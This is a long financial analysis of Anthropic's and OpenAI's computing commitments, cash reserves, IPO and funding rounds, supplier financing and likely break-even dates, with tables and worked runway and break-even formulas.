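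The share of its commitments that Anthropic can't cancel depends on which commitments are counted. AIStockWire lists $671.5 billion of contracts for computing power, of which $441.7 billion, or 66%, is non-cancellable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) covers the wider total of purchases and leases, and reports that about $213.8 billion of it is in arrangements that Anthropic or a supplier can end, or that start only if certain conditions are met. The other 76% has no such exit. Even "non-cancellable" contracts usually end if the supplier fails badly enough, so these shares are upper limits on what Anthropic must pay if its suppliers don't deliver.

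The $900.9 billion also excludes agreements with no fixed price, under which Anthropic estimates it will pay another $150–175 billion. Most of this, an estimated $125–150 billion, is for Google's AI chips, called TPUs, which suppliers are due to deliver between 2028 and 2031. Including these agreements would bring the total to $1.05–1.08 trillion. Some costs have no upper limit. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) notes that some of Anthropic's 20-year power and data centre deals pass on the full cost of fuel.

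### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic's first public filing, on 26 October, left the total for its computing commitments blank. Journalists had to add up the contracts themselves, and they didn't all include the same ones. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* had already reported a figure from the confidential draft in September. After the public filing, Forlini published one total, Kahn two and Tully one.

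| Published | Total, $ billion | What it counts |
|---|---:|---|
| September | at least 518 | Spending with six partners over a decade |
| 26 October | 542–567 | Computing deals of $417 billion, plus the TPU estimate |
| 26 October | at least 475 | Cloud purchases only |
| 26 October | up to 750 | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| 27 October | 630 | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment |
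| 2 November | 895.4 | All purchase commitments and leases |
| 10 November | 900.9 | All purchase commitments and leases |

The seven contracts Tully counts total $630 billion, of which Anthropic can't cancel 70%, or $441 billion. The total rose to $895.4 billion within a week, mostly because the later figure also includes smaller contracts and building leases. A little of the increase was new commitments, such as the rise in the minimum for Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

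Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's fixed and minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026, while its leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Agreements that Anthropic signed or amended after June added about $245 billion more.

### When the payments fall due

EconoTimes reports the schedule from the 10 November filing. The averages are approximate, partly because the first figure is based on when payments fall due and the others on when Anthropic incurs the costs.

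| Period | $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | 381 | 117 |
| 2031 – 2045 | 449 | 30 |

The $70.7 billion due in the first year is 87% of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate. If sales stayed at that level, about $10 billion would be left for everything else. Anthropic's other costs were running at about $18 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding share-based pay and the donation charge, so the company would be about $8 billion short. It has to keep growing to cover its existing commitments. Those commitments are a minimum, and Anthropic can buy more computing.

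The first year's payments are almost 80% higher than the annualized compute bill for the third quarter. They then rise again through the end of 2030, and the average over the whole period is about $106 billion a year. This spending on computing alone is more than Anthropic's current revenue run rate.

The low average after 2030 covers only what Anthropic has signed so far. A lab that still wants to compete in 2035 will need chips that nobody has designed yet, so Anthropic's spending in those years could exceed that average.

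### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has no public filing that lists its contracts. AIStockWire pieced together a total of $730.4 billion in commitments from suppliers' filings and company announcements. Amazon's figure in the table is the $248 billion it is due from OpenAI and Anthropic combined, minus Anthropic's $110 billion.

| OpenAI's supplier | $ billion | Can OpenAI cancel? |
|---|---:|---|
| Oracle | about 300 | Not disclosed |
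| Microsoft | 250 | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | 138 | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | 42.4 | Partly |

The total is at face value and includes some contracts with a maximum rather than a fixed price, so OpenAI may end up paying less. The missing cancellation terms are a bigger problem, because for 94% of the money, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is as firmly bound as Anthropic is to Google or has exits like the one in Anthropic's SpaceX deal.

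The most famous figure for OpenAI is much larger. In November 2025 Altman wrote that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, which included planned data centres as well as signed contracts. In February 2026 the press reported that OpenAI was giving investors a target of about $600 billion in computing spending through 2030.

If spread evenly over each period, planned spending fell by about a third, from $175 billion a year ($1.4 trillion over eight years) to $120 billion a year ($600 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030). The total fell by more than half partly because the later figure covers fewer years. Even a third may overstate the cut, because spending in a plan like this usually rises over time, and the shorter period leaves out the most expensive years.

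Later totals of about $750 billion and $856 billion are harder to interpret. The $750 billion is close to AIStockWire's count of signed contracts but may not measure the same thing. Without a list of contracts and dates, it's unclear whether a higher total reflects new contracts, more years, or the addition of leases. The $730.4 billion is the best of these figures for judging what OpenAI owes, because it includes only signed contracts with named suppliers.

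OpenAI has committed to buy more computing relative to its sales than Anthropic has. AIStockWire estimates that OpenAI's contracts equal about 15 times its revenue run rate of $50 billion, compared with about 8 times for Anthropic. Press reports from 2025 said OpenAI's Oracle contract runs for about five years from 2027. That would mean paying Oracle around $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's current run rate.

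### Why labs sign long contracts

Short-term capacity is expensive, as Anthropic found in the third quarter, and often scarce. Global Data Center Hub quotes the company as saying it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and admitting that it has underestimated its needs before. The shortage also affects customers. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which usage limits had slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT.

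Suppliers also need long contracts to build. A developer that wants to borrow a few billion dollars for a data centre has to show the bank who will pay the rent. A signed lease from a lab does that, so the lab gets a building without paying for its construction. Similarly, few lenders would finance a gas plant for one data centre unless somebody had agreed to buy the plant's electricity for decades.

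In exchange for this security, the lab gives up the savings if computing gets cheaper. Suppose a lab agrees in 2026 to pay $10 billion a year for capacity until 2033, and by 2030 new chips do the same work for half the price. A rival that signs in 2030 would pay $5 billion a year for the same capacity, while the first lab would still pay $10 billion. A contract that lets the lab switch to newer chips would reduce this risk, though a supplier would probably charge for it.

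Labs therefore have to decide how much growth to plan for. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the low end of its expectations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

### What changes when Anthropic runs its own equipment

Anthropic is also starting to assemble its own data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the sites, and Anthropic supplies the chips. The first site opened in 2026. Tully says the company buys chips in some cases, but so far it has mostly leased them. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its equipment leases come to $125.2 billion of rent over five years, excluding interest.

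Anthropic expects the programme to save money in the long run. That is plausible, because a cloud company's price includes a profit, and a lab that keeps its chips busy day and night has less need to pay for the flexibility of the cloud. The programme also lets Anthropic commit to a building early and choose the chips later.

In return, Anthropic takes on risks that used to belong to its suppliers. A cloud company largely bears the risk that its own chips break or become outdated, but Anthropic may still owe rent on leased chips that sit idle because a building isn't ready. Its power contracts can also outlast its chips by 15 years, so it will have to refill the same buildings with new equipment several times. As the leases begin, more of its commitments will move from the notes to its financial statements onto the balance sheet.

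Anthropic can defer some of the rent on equipment it leases from the chip company Broadcom. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, or promises to pay later, in place of quarterly rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. In three years, $1 billion of unpaid rent grows to $1.31 billion at 9% or $1.47 billion at 13%.

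In another reported deal, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone planned to raise about $36 billion for a separate company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment. That company would be the borrower, so Anthropic would not report the loan as its own debt. But the rent would have to be high enough to repay the lenders, and Anthropic would record a liability for the rent once the lease started.

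### If demand falls short

A lab with too much computing would probably use some of it for research first, since it has already paid for it, and could then try to resell the rest if its contracts allow. Say it has committed to $10 billion of computing a year and needs only $7 billion. If the market price has halved, it would resell the spare $3 billion of capacity for $1.5 billion and lose the other $1.5 billion. How far the price falls depends on why the lab has too much. If its customers have gone to a rival, the rival needs more chips and may pay close to full price. If customers are buying less AI from everyone, all the labs will be trying to sell at once.

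Anthropic could also cancel some of its commitments. The first periods of its SpaceX agreements end in January and March 2027, after which it can leave with 90 days' notice. That would free it from about $37 billion a year by the middle of 2027, and is the best reason to think that Anthropic is less exposed in the near term than the $900.9 billion suggests. But SpaceX has the same right to leave. If computing became scarcer, it could end the deal and sell to someone who would pay more.

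The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft offer no such exit, so Anthropic would have to renegotiate. It would have some bargaining power because all three own shares in the company, and a supplier that insisted on full payment could destroy the value of its own stake. A supplier might accept lower payments over a longer period, or some shares in place of cash. Zinner points out that a minimum gives a supplier a right to the money but no assurance that Anthropic will have it. If a lab defaulted, the supplier could sue, take back the capacity and rent it to somebody else at whatever price it could then get.

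How much a default would hurt depends on the supplier's size. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's own revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---:|
| Nscale | about 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

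Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon could lose Anthropic as a customer and remain very profitable, though they would grow more slowly. Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up about 19% of the backlog of signed orders at Amazon's cloud business, according to Sean. The contract is nearly all of Nscale's business.

Oracle is the large company most exposed to OpenAI. Payments of $60 billion a year would exceed Oracle's revenue of $57 billion in the year to May 2025. The contract also made up more than half of Oracle's $523 billion backlog at the end of November 2025. Unlike Google or Microsoft, Oracle has had to borrow heavily to build the capacity. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45–50 billion that year from lenders and shareholders. If OpenAI paid late or asked for less capacity, Oracle would still owe its lenders and would have to look for new tenants for the data centres it had built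 for OpenAI.

Smaller cloud companies are already struggling to raise money. Patience reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield about 15%, a rate lenders demand when they see a real chance of not being repaid. He adds that Nvidia, which has helped to finance such companies, has said its support will be "disciplined and selective". These suppliers could fail to build what they promised even if demand for AI holds up. Anthropic would then owe less than its filings suggest, but it would also have less computing to sell and might have to return to the short-term market to make up the shortfall.

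## How long can the labs' cash and capital last?

Anthropic had roughly $240 billion after its November 2026 share sale, enough to pay for its signed computing contracts through 2030 even if its sales stopped growing. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, the money left from its last large funding round would probably last another one to two years.

### Cash divided by burn

**Runway** is how long a company's existing cash will last. The simplest way to calculate it is to divide cash by burn. A lab that has $60 billion and burns $2.5 billion a month has a runway of 24 months.

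That answer is right only if burn stays the same. If burn grows by a fraction g every month, and R is the runway from the simple calculation, then:

- months until the cash runs out = ln(1 + g × R) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to the lab with $60 billion and adds a case in which a large bill comes due.

| What happens to the lab's burn | Months until the cash runs out |
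|---|---:|
| Stays at $2.5 billion a month | 24 |
| Grows 5% a month | 16 |
| Grows 10% a month | 13 |
| Stays the same, but an extra $20 billion falls due in month 10 | 16 |
| Shrinks 5% a month | never |

In the last case the lab burns only $50 billion in total, so it always has some cash left.

A lab also has to raise money well before its cash runs out. A funding round can take months, and investors will demand better terms from a lab that is nearly out of cash.

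### Anthropic's cash

Anthropic did not burn cash in the first half of 2026. Tully reports that its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash, and that it spent $482 million on equipment and buildings. Operations probably brought in cash in the third quarter too, since the company made an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, though that profit is only a rough guide to cash flow.

Reports give three figures for the money Anthropic had before it listed:

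| Date | $ billion | What the figure covers |
|---|---:|---|
| 30 June 2026 | 122 | Cash and short-term investments |
| Probably 30 June 2026 | 131 | Money "on hand" |
| 30 September 2026 | 146.6 | Cash, short-term investments and an available credit line |

The $131 billion comes from Mowshowitz, who was writing about the original filing, whose accounts ended in June. The extra $9 billion may be investments that take longer to mature. Nolan gives the September figure, which includes money that Anthropic could borrow but hadn't. In August, Reuters' *Anthropic’s pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that banks were likely to provide more than the roughly $10 billion the company had requested. If the credit line is $10–15 billion, Anthropic had about $132–137 billion of its own at the end of September.

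That is $10–15 billion more than in June, and its operations probably brought in less than that. Some of the increase may have come from investors, for example in late payments for the May funding round.

Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by October, according to Mowshowitz, who concluded that it "has spent very little money". Anthropic did still have most of what it had raised, but $95 billion of the total came from two rounds in February and May 2026, so it had had little time to spend that money.

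Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves than Anthropic at the end of June. Anthropic also had $6.2 billion of debt. Ortutay notes that the company calls this "substantial", but it is only about 5% of its cash.

### The November share sale

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 18 November, above the $70–78 range it had first set. Reports of the amount raised vary from $79 billion to $118 billion because they count different parts of the sale.

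| Part of the sale | $ billion | Who receives the money |
|---|---:|---|
| 956.4 million new shares | 79.4 | Anthropic |
| 23.6 million existing shares | 2.0 | Selling shareholders |
| **Public offering** | **81.3** | |
| Non-voting shares for seven business partners | 26 | Anthropic |
| Extra shares, if the bankers use their option | up to about 12.6 | Anthropic |

Ortutay's $81 billion covers the whole public offering, including shares sold by existing holders. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, gives the $79.4 billion that went to the company, the partners' $26 billion and the maximum of $118 billion. Anthropic therefore received at least $105 billion before bankers' fees. That and its September balance total about $240 billion.

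Investors ordered close to seven times the shares on offer in Anthropic's IPO, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, although the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 13% since early October. The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion investors had expected over the summer. At the higher valuation, the same new shares would have raised about $27 billion more.

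### OpenAI's cash

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to a report in The Information cited by Dina. The earlier forecast must have been about $25 billion. The company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, when it forecasts that revenue will triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If customers pay roughly when OpenAI records the revenue, its total spending would rise by nearly as much as its revenue, from about $80 billion to $145 billion.

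OpenAI doesn't publish its cash balance, but its fundraising allows a rough estimate. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to a TechCrunch report cited by the blog anintent. If investors have paid all of it, $77 billion will be left after the year's burn. However, Amazon made $35 billion of its $50 billion commitment conditional. If it hasn't paid that part, $42 billion will be left. Both estimates exclude any cash OpenAI held at the start of the year.

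OpenAI's main funding rounds add up to about $180 billion, including money that investors have promised but may not have paid. The total consists of about $13 billion from Microsoft, $6.6 billion from a round in 2024, $40 billion from one in 2025 and $122 billion from one in 2026.

In early December, OpenAI was still trying to close a new round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had cut its target to $20 billion and given investors more time to decide. That $20 billion would last about five months at the 2026 burn rate. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at less than $1.25 trillion unless the market's view of AI improves quickly. That would explain investors' hesitation, since going public at a lower valuation would leave anyone who joined the round with a paper loss.

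### Two estimates of runway

The table estimates each lab's runway under two scenarios. In the first, cash flow continues at its 2026 pace. In the second, sales stay at their autumn run rates, $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI, while the labs spend what they have planned or signed for.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, $ billion | about 240 | 42–77, plus any left from 2025 |
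| Runway if cash flow continues at its 2026 pace | No burn, so no limit | 11–21 months |
| Runway if sales stop growing | Beyond 2030 | 5–14 months |

If Anthropic's sales stayed flat, it would be about $8 billion short in the year to September 2027. From then until the end of 2030, payments under its signed computing contracts average $117 billion a year. With other cash costs of about $18 billion a year, the annual shortfall would grow to about $54 billion. The total shortfall would be about $185 billion, leaving Anthropic with about $55 billion.

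This estimate is generous because it includes only the computing that Anthropic has already agreed to buy. If Anthropic also kept spending $5 billion a quarter on short-term capacity, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, its cash would run out during 2030. A 25% fall in sales would have about the same effect.

**OpenAI with flat sales.** If OpenAI sold $50 billion in 2027 and still spent $145 billion, it would burn $95 billion. Serving fewer customers would save about $31 billion at its 2025 cost of 57 cents per dollar of revenue, which would reduce the burn to $64 billion. In practice OpenAI would cut spending before the money ran out, so the 5–14 months is better read as the time it would have to do so or to find new investors.

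Every $10 billion that OpenAI carried over from 2025 would cover almost three more months of cash burn at the 2026 pace. But burn may not stay at that pace, since OpenAI's July plan showed $278 billion of negative free cash flow from 2026 to 2030.

Even under assumptions generous to OpenAI, Anthropic's position is much stronger. It has several times as much cash and didn't need to use any of it to run the business in the first half of 2026.

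### What each kind of capital costs

| Source | What the lab gives up | If the lab does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Part of the company | It owes investors nothing |
| Convertible notes | Usually some interest, then shares | It may have to repay the notes in cash |
| Bank debt | Interest and repayment | It still has to pay |
| Supplier finance | Rent or interest, and some freedom to buy elsewhere | It still has to pay, and may lose the equipment |

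The higher a lab's valuation, the smaller the stake it has to sell to raise a given sum. In March 2025 Anthropic sold 5.7% of the company for $3.5 billion, at a valuation of $61.5 billion. In November 2026 it sold about 5.3% to the public for $79.4 billion. A lab whose value is rising quickly therefore has a reason to delay selling shares for as long as it can afford to.

Convertible notes can be very expensive for a lab that does well. Amazon invested about $8 billion in Anthropic from 2023 onwards. By April 2026, it held $42.2 billion of convertible notes and $32 billion of non-voting preferred stock, according to Fortune. Together, these were worth about nine times what Amazon had invested.

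Borrowing costs a lab less than selling shares if it succeeds, but is more dangerous if it doesn't. If OpenAI needed $20 billion, it could borrow the money for five years at 10%, paying $10 billion in interest before repaying the loan. Or it could sell 1.6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If OpenAI's value then tripled, that stake would be worth $60 billion, twice the $30 billion it would have paid a lender. If the company failed, the shareholders would lose their money, whereas a lender could have forced it into bankruptcy.

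OpenAI plans to borrow to pay for its growth, but Dina reports that it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes loans more expensive. Ortutay adds that borrowing costs have risen for the whole sector, partly because lenders fear that AI companies have taken on too much debt.

Suppliers can help a lab borrow more cheaply by backing the debt with their own credit. *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) describes a $16 billion financing package for a Texas site where Anthropic will be the main tenant. Google is backing the senior debt, which the borrower must repay first. Those lenders can seek repayment from Google if Anthropic stops paying rent, so they should accept a lower interest rate.

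In a larger deal, a new company will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. EconoTimes expects the first deliveries in 2027 (*Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic*, 2026). Bulusu names Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone as the deal's backers (*Major US banks back $63bn facility for Anthropic's compute usage*, 2026). Broadcom may carry some of the risk in such deals. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it guarantees $29 billion of one chip-leasing company's $35 billion debt.

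### When suppliers invest in their customers

Several of the labs' largest investors also sell them computing power. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. In early 2026 Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI increased its contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion, to $138 billion. Google and Nvidia were among the seven partners that bought Anthropic's non-voting shares in November.

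Some of this money is still to come. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites an Amazon report from July that shows $15.0 billion left on a facility for Anthropic. The facility expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", so it would expire in May 2029 if the listing counts as one. Cape Fear Advisors describe an Amazon credit facility that depends on the delivery of computing.

To see why these deals worry people, suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on the company's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chip company reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of gross profit, and it owns $10 billion of the lab's shares. But the lab has in effect paid for the chips with those shares. No money has come in from outside the two companies, and the chip company has $3 billion less cash than before.

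Critics say such deals make demand for AI look larger than it is. The supplier's sales rise, which supports its share price and its ability to invest in more labs. The new capacity and higher valuation then help the lab raise more money. The short seller Jim Chanos has compared Nvidia's investments to those of Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that lent customers money to buy its products in the late 1990s. When many of those customers failed, Lucent lost the loans and future sales.

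Defenders of supplier financing usually reply that suppliers have always financed their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. A supplier knows its customer's business better than a bank does, and it can often resell the equipment if the customer stops paying. Nvidia has also rejected the comparison with Lucent and told analysts in November 2025 that it doesn't rely on vendor financing to increase revenue.

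A deal inflates demand if the lab would not have bought the computing without the investment. Anthropic probably would have bought it anyway. It paid well above its usual price for short-term capacity in the third quarter, which a company with too little real demand would have no reason to do. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was also far more than its compute bill, so customers' money could have paid the whole bill.

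The criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI, which spent $2.35 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Investors paid for more than half of that spending, and some of them were also OpenAI's suppliers. Without their money, OpenAI would have had to buy less computing or find other backers. Even so, Amazon's $50 billion would cover only 36% of what OpenAI has agreed to buy from it. If OpenAI can't find the rest elsewhere, Amazon will lose sales as well as the value of its stake in OpenAI.

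Supplier finance also ties these companies' fortunes together. If AI shares fall, suppliers have less money to invest just as other investors become more cautious. Partners may also want to sell their stakes. Their non-voting Class N shares generally convert to voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### What a large fundraising says about a lab

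Raising a lot of money makes a lab financially safer, because it has longer to become profitable and suppliers can be more confident that it will pay them. A large raise also means that investors who have studied the company expect its value to rise. They may know things that outsiders don't, especially in private rounds.

A lab may raise a large round to cover large losses. OpenAI's $122 billion round was one of the biggest in history, and the company expects to burn more than a third of that sum within the year. The share of its funding that a lab still holds is a better guide to its financial health than the amount it raised, provided it has had time to spend the money.

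The valuation is an even weaker guide. Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion and was worth $1.4 trillion within about two weeks, though its published accounts had not changed. That is only 12% more than the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, despite the large difference in their losses. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

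## When might the labs break even?

Anthropic made an operating profit in one quarter of 2026, and it could make one for all of 2027 if its sales keep growing by a few percent a month. OpenAI spends more than twice what it takes in, and its July 2026 plan suggests it will burn cash until about 2030.

### Three meanings of break-even

The easiest kind of break-even to reach is a single profitable quarter. Anthropic had one in the second quarter of 2026 but made a loss in the third. Quarterly results depend heavily on timing, and a lab can make a profit in the second quarter only because its next big training run starts in July.

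**Sustained operating profit**, meaning four profitable quarters in a row, is a better test because a year usually includes the development of at least one new model and any seasonal dip in sales. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so it needs a fourth-quarter profit above that amount to be profitable for the year. If revenue rises by 20% from the third quarter and the margin returns to the second quarter's 8%, it would make about $1.7 billion in the fourth quarter and just under $0.5 billion for the year. Any share-based pay resulting from the November listing could easily turn that into a loss.

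The hardest kind of break-even to reach is **repaying past losses**, when a lab has generated as much cash as it ever burned. Suppose a lab burns $40 billion over three years, covers its costs in the fourth, and then generates $10 billion, $20 billion and $30 billion in the next three. It stops burning cash in year four but doesn't recover the $40 billion until year seven.

Anthropic is much closer to breaking even overall than the amount it has raised suggests. By Mowshowitz's figures, it had used up only about $10 billion of that money, or $16 billion including what it had borrowed. At the pace of its free cash flow in the first half of 2026, it would recover that in about two years. It would take much longer if the computing it has ordered costs more than customers pay for it.

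OpenAI plans to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If it then generated $70 billion in cash a year, or 20% of its forecast 2030 revenue of $350 billion, it would need four more years to recover the money. Investors also expect a return. At 10% a year, a dollar invested in 2026 would have to grow to $2.14 by 2034.

### When income catches up with spending

A simple formula estimates when a lab will stop burning cash. Call its yearly revenue R and its yearly outlay C. If revenue grows at a rate r and outlay at a rate c, then after t years revenue is R × (1+r)^t and outlay is C × (1+c)^t. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives:

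- t = ln(C/R) / ln((1+r)/(1+c))

The top of the fraction measures how far apart revenue and outlay are now, and the bottom measures how quickly the gap closes. Under this formula, a lab that spends more than it earns breaks even only if its revenue grows faster than its outlay.

OpenAI's forecasts imply that revenue will grow by 200%, from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, while spending will grow by 81%, from about $80 billion to $145 billion. The table also includes two pairs of slower growth rates. Its break-even dates are measured from the middle of 2026 because the starting figures are totals for that year.

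| Yearly growth in revenue and outlay | Years to break-even | Date | Yearly revenue by then |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 200% and 81% | 1.6 | Early 2028 | $212 billion |
| 100% and 60% | 3.7 | Early 2030 | $456 billion |
| 60% and 50% | 12.8 | 2039 | $14 trillion |

The last case can't happen, because revenue of $14 trillion would be nearly half the yearly output of the US economy, and no investor would fund the losses before that point. A lab growing at those rates would have to slow its spending long before 2039 or fail.

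The formula's least realistic assumption is that revenue and spending grow at constant rates. Revenue that triples in one year rarely triples again in the next, and a lab's contracts make its spending rise in steps as data centres open. The formula also treats revenue and spending as independent, but more sales mean more inference to pay for, and a lab that cuts research to save money may have a weaker model to sell a year later. Interest and early payments from customers can also change the break-even date.

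The formula doesn't show how much money a lab needs to survive until it breaks even. In the second case, OpenAI would burn about $58 billion in 2027, $65 billion in 2028 and $48 billion in 2029. Its losses would grow for two years before they shrank, even though its revenue would grow much faster than its outlay throughout.

Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were only 3% higher than its revenue. If its revenue grew by 60% a year and its costs by 50%, it would reach operating break-even in about six months. At the same growth rates, OpenAI would take almost 13 years to break even on cash. But a lab this close to break-even can also go from profit to loss quickly. Anthropic did so between the second and third quarters, when its revenue grew by 47% and its costs by 66%.

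### What OpenAI has forecast

OpenAI has moved its profit date back once and raised its estimate of 2026 cash burn several times. The Information reported the table's 2024 and September 2025 forecasts, and The Wall Street Journal reported the November 2025 forecast. The May and July figures come from Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report about a presentation for a computing deal. The run-rate target comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026).

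| Date of forecast | What OpenAI expected | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | First profit in 2029 | OpenAI moved the date to 2030 |
| September 2025 | Burn of $17 billion in 2026 and $115 billion from 2025 to 2029 | It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 |
| November 2025 | First profit in 2030 | – |
| May 2026 | Free cash flow of −$305 billion from 2026 to 2030 | It changed this to −$278 billion in July |
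| July 2026 | Revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030 | It now expects $35 billion in 2026 |
| Autumn 2026 | Run rate of at least $70 billion at the end of the year | The run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November |
| December 2026 | Revenue of $105 billion and burn of $40 billion in 2027 | – |

Forecasts of yearly revenue have been more accurate than forecasts of spending, though a forecast made in July is easier to get right because half the year is already over. OpenAI's latest estimate of its 2026 burn is more than two and a half times its estimate from 15 months earlier. That record is a reason to expect the 2027 burn to exceed $40 billion.

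The July plan also suggests that the company didn't expect its 2027 growth rates to last. If it burns $85 billion in 2026 and 2027 combined, it would have to burn another $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year, to match the plan's total. It could still generate cash in 2030, but only if it burned almost $100 billion a year in 2028 and 2029. The two forecasts were made five months apart, so they may not be fully consistent.

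*OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (Bao (鲍), 2026), a Chinese account of the same presentation, puts OpenAI's planned revenue for the five years at about $840 billion. OpenAI expects to spend slightly more than that, about $856 billion, on computing and infrastructure over the same period.

Bao attributes the improvement from $305 billion to $278 billion partly to better sales. Stan offers another explanation, that partners are financing much of the construction. OpenAI would then pay some of the cost as rent after 2030, which would lower the five-year burn without making the business more profitable.

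The $105 billion forecast for 2027 is probably for the full year's revenue, because OpenAI compares it with $35 billion for 2026, which matches the revenue it is on course to recognise and is well below its run rate. But EconoTimes points out that the projection isn't defined as either a full year's revenue or a run rate. If it were a run rate for the end of 2027, revenue for the year would be lower and break-even further away.

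### What Anthropic has forecast

Augment reports that in summer 2025, Anthropic told investors not to expect a full-year profit before 2028. Anthropic then made a quarterly profit about two years ahead of that date, and its nine-month operating loss in 2026 was only 4% of revenue. The guidance was about full years, so it could still prove right, but it now looks too cautious, mainly because Anthropic's sales grew far more in 2026 than it had planned.

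Anthropic's forecast for the second quarter of 2026 was also too low. When it gave investors that forecast, it warned that computing commitments coming due might make later quarters unprofitable. Anthropic did lose money in the third quarter, but because it had committed to too little computing capacity and had to buy more at short notice.

Anthropic gives no date for lasting profit in its S-1. Kahn quotes the company's warning that it must grow quickly to pay for what it has ordered.

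### Buying computing before demand is known

Amodei has described this purchasing decision as one of the main risks in running a frontier lab. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a lab has to decide in 2026 how much computing it will need in 2028. It will have to turn customers away if it orders too little, and may not be able to pay if it orders too much.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he couldn't buy as much computing as the company's past growth seemed to justify. Sales had been growing about tenfold a year. If Anthropic ordered enough computing to keep growing at that rate and the growth came just one year late, he said, the company would go bankrupt.

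A hypothetical example shows why a one-year delay can do so much damage. Suppose a lab sold $10 billion in 2026 and expects to sell $30 billion in 2027 and $90 billion in 2028. It needs 50 cents of computing for each dollar of sales, and it has to order that computing in 2026 and can't cancel.

| $ billion | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computing ordered in 2026 | 15 | 45 |
| Other costs | 6 | 12 |
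| Sales if demand arrives on time | 30 | 90 |
| **Result if demand arrives on time** | **9** | **33** |
| Sales if demand arrives a year late | 10 | 30 |
| **Result if demand arrives a year late** | **−11** | **−27** |

If demand comes late, the lab loses $38 billion over the two years. In 2029 customers want the $90 billion of service the lab had forecast, and it can make $33 billion with the computing it already has. But if it started 2027 with $25 billion in cash and can't raise more, it runs out of money in the middle of 2028.

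The lab could instead have placed an order a third as large, enough for $10 billion of sales in 2027 and $30 billion in 2028. The smaller order protects it against a delay, but if demand arrives on time, the lab has to turn away $80 billion of business over the two years, and rivals may keep those customers. It might also rent extra computing at short notice, for 50% more in this example.

| Result for 2027 and 2028 combined, $ billion | Demand on time | Demand a year late |
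|---|---:|---:|
| Large order | 42 | −38 |
| Small order | 2 | 2 |
| Small order, plus short-term computing if needed | 22 | 2 |

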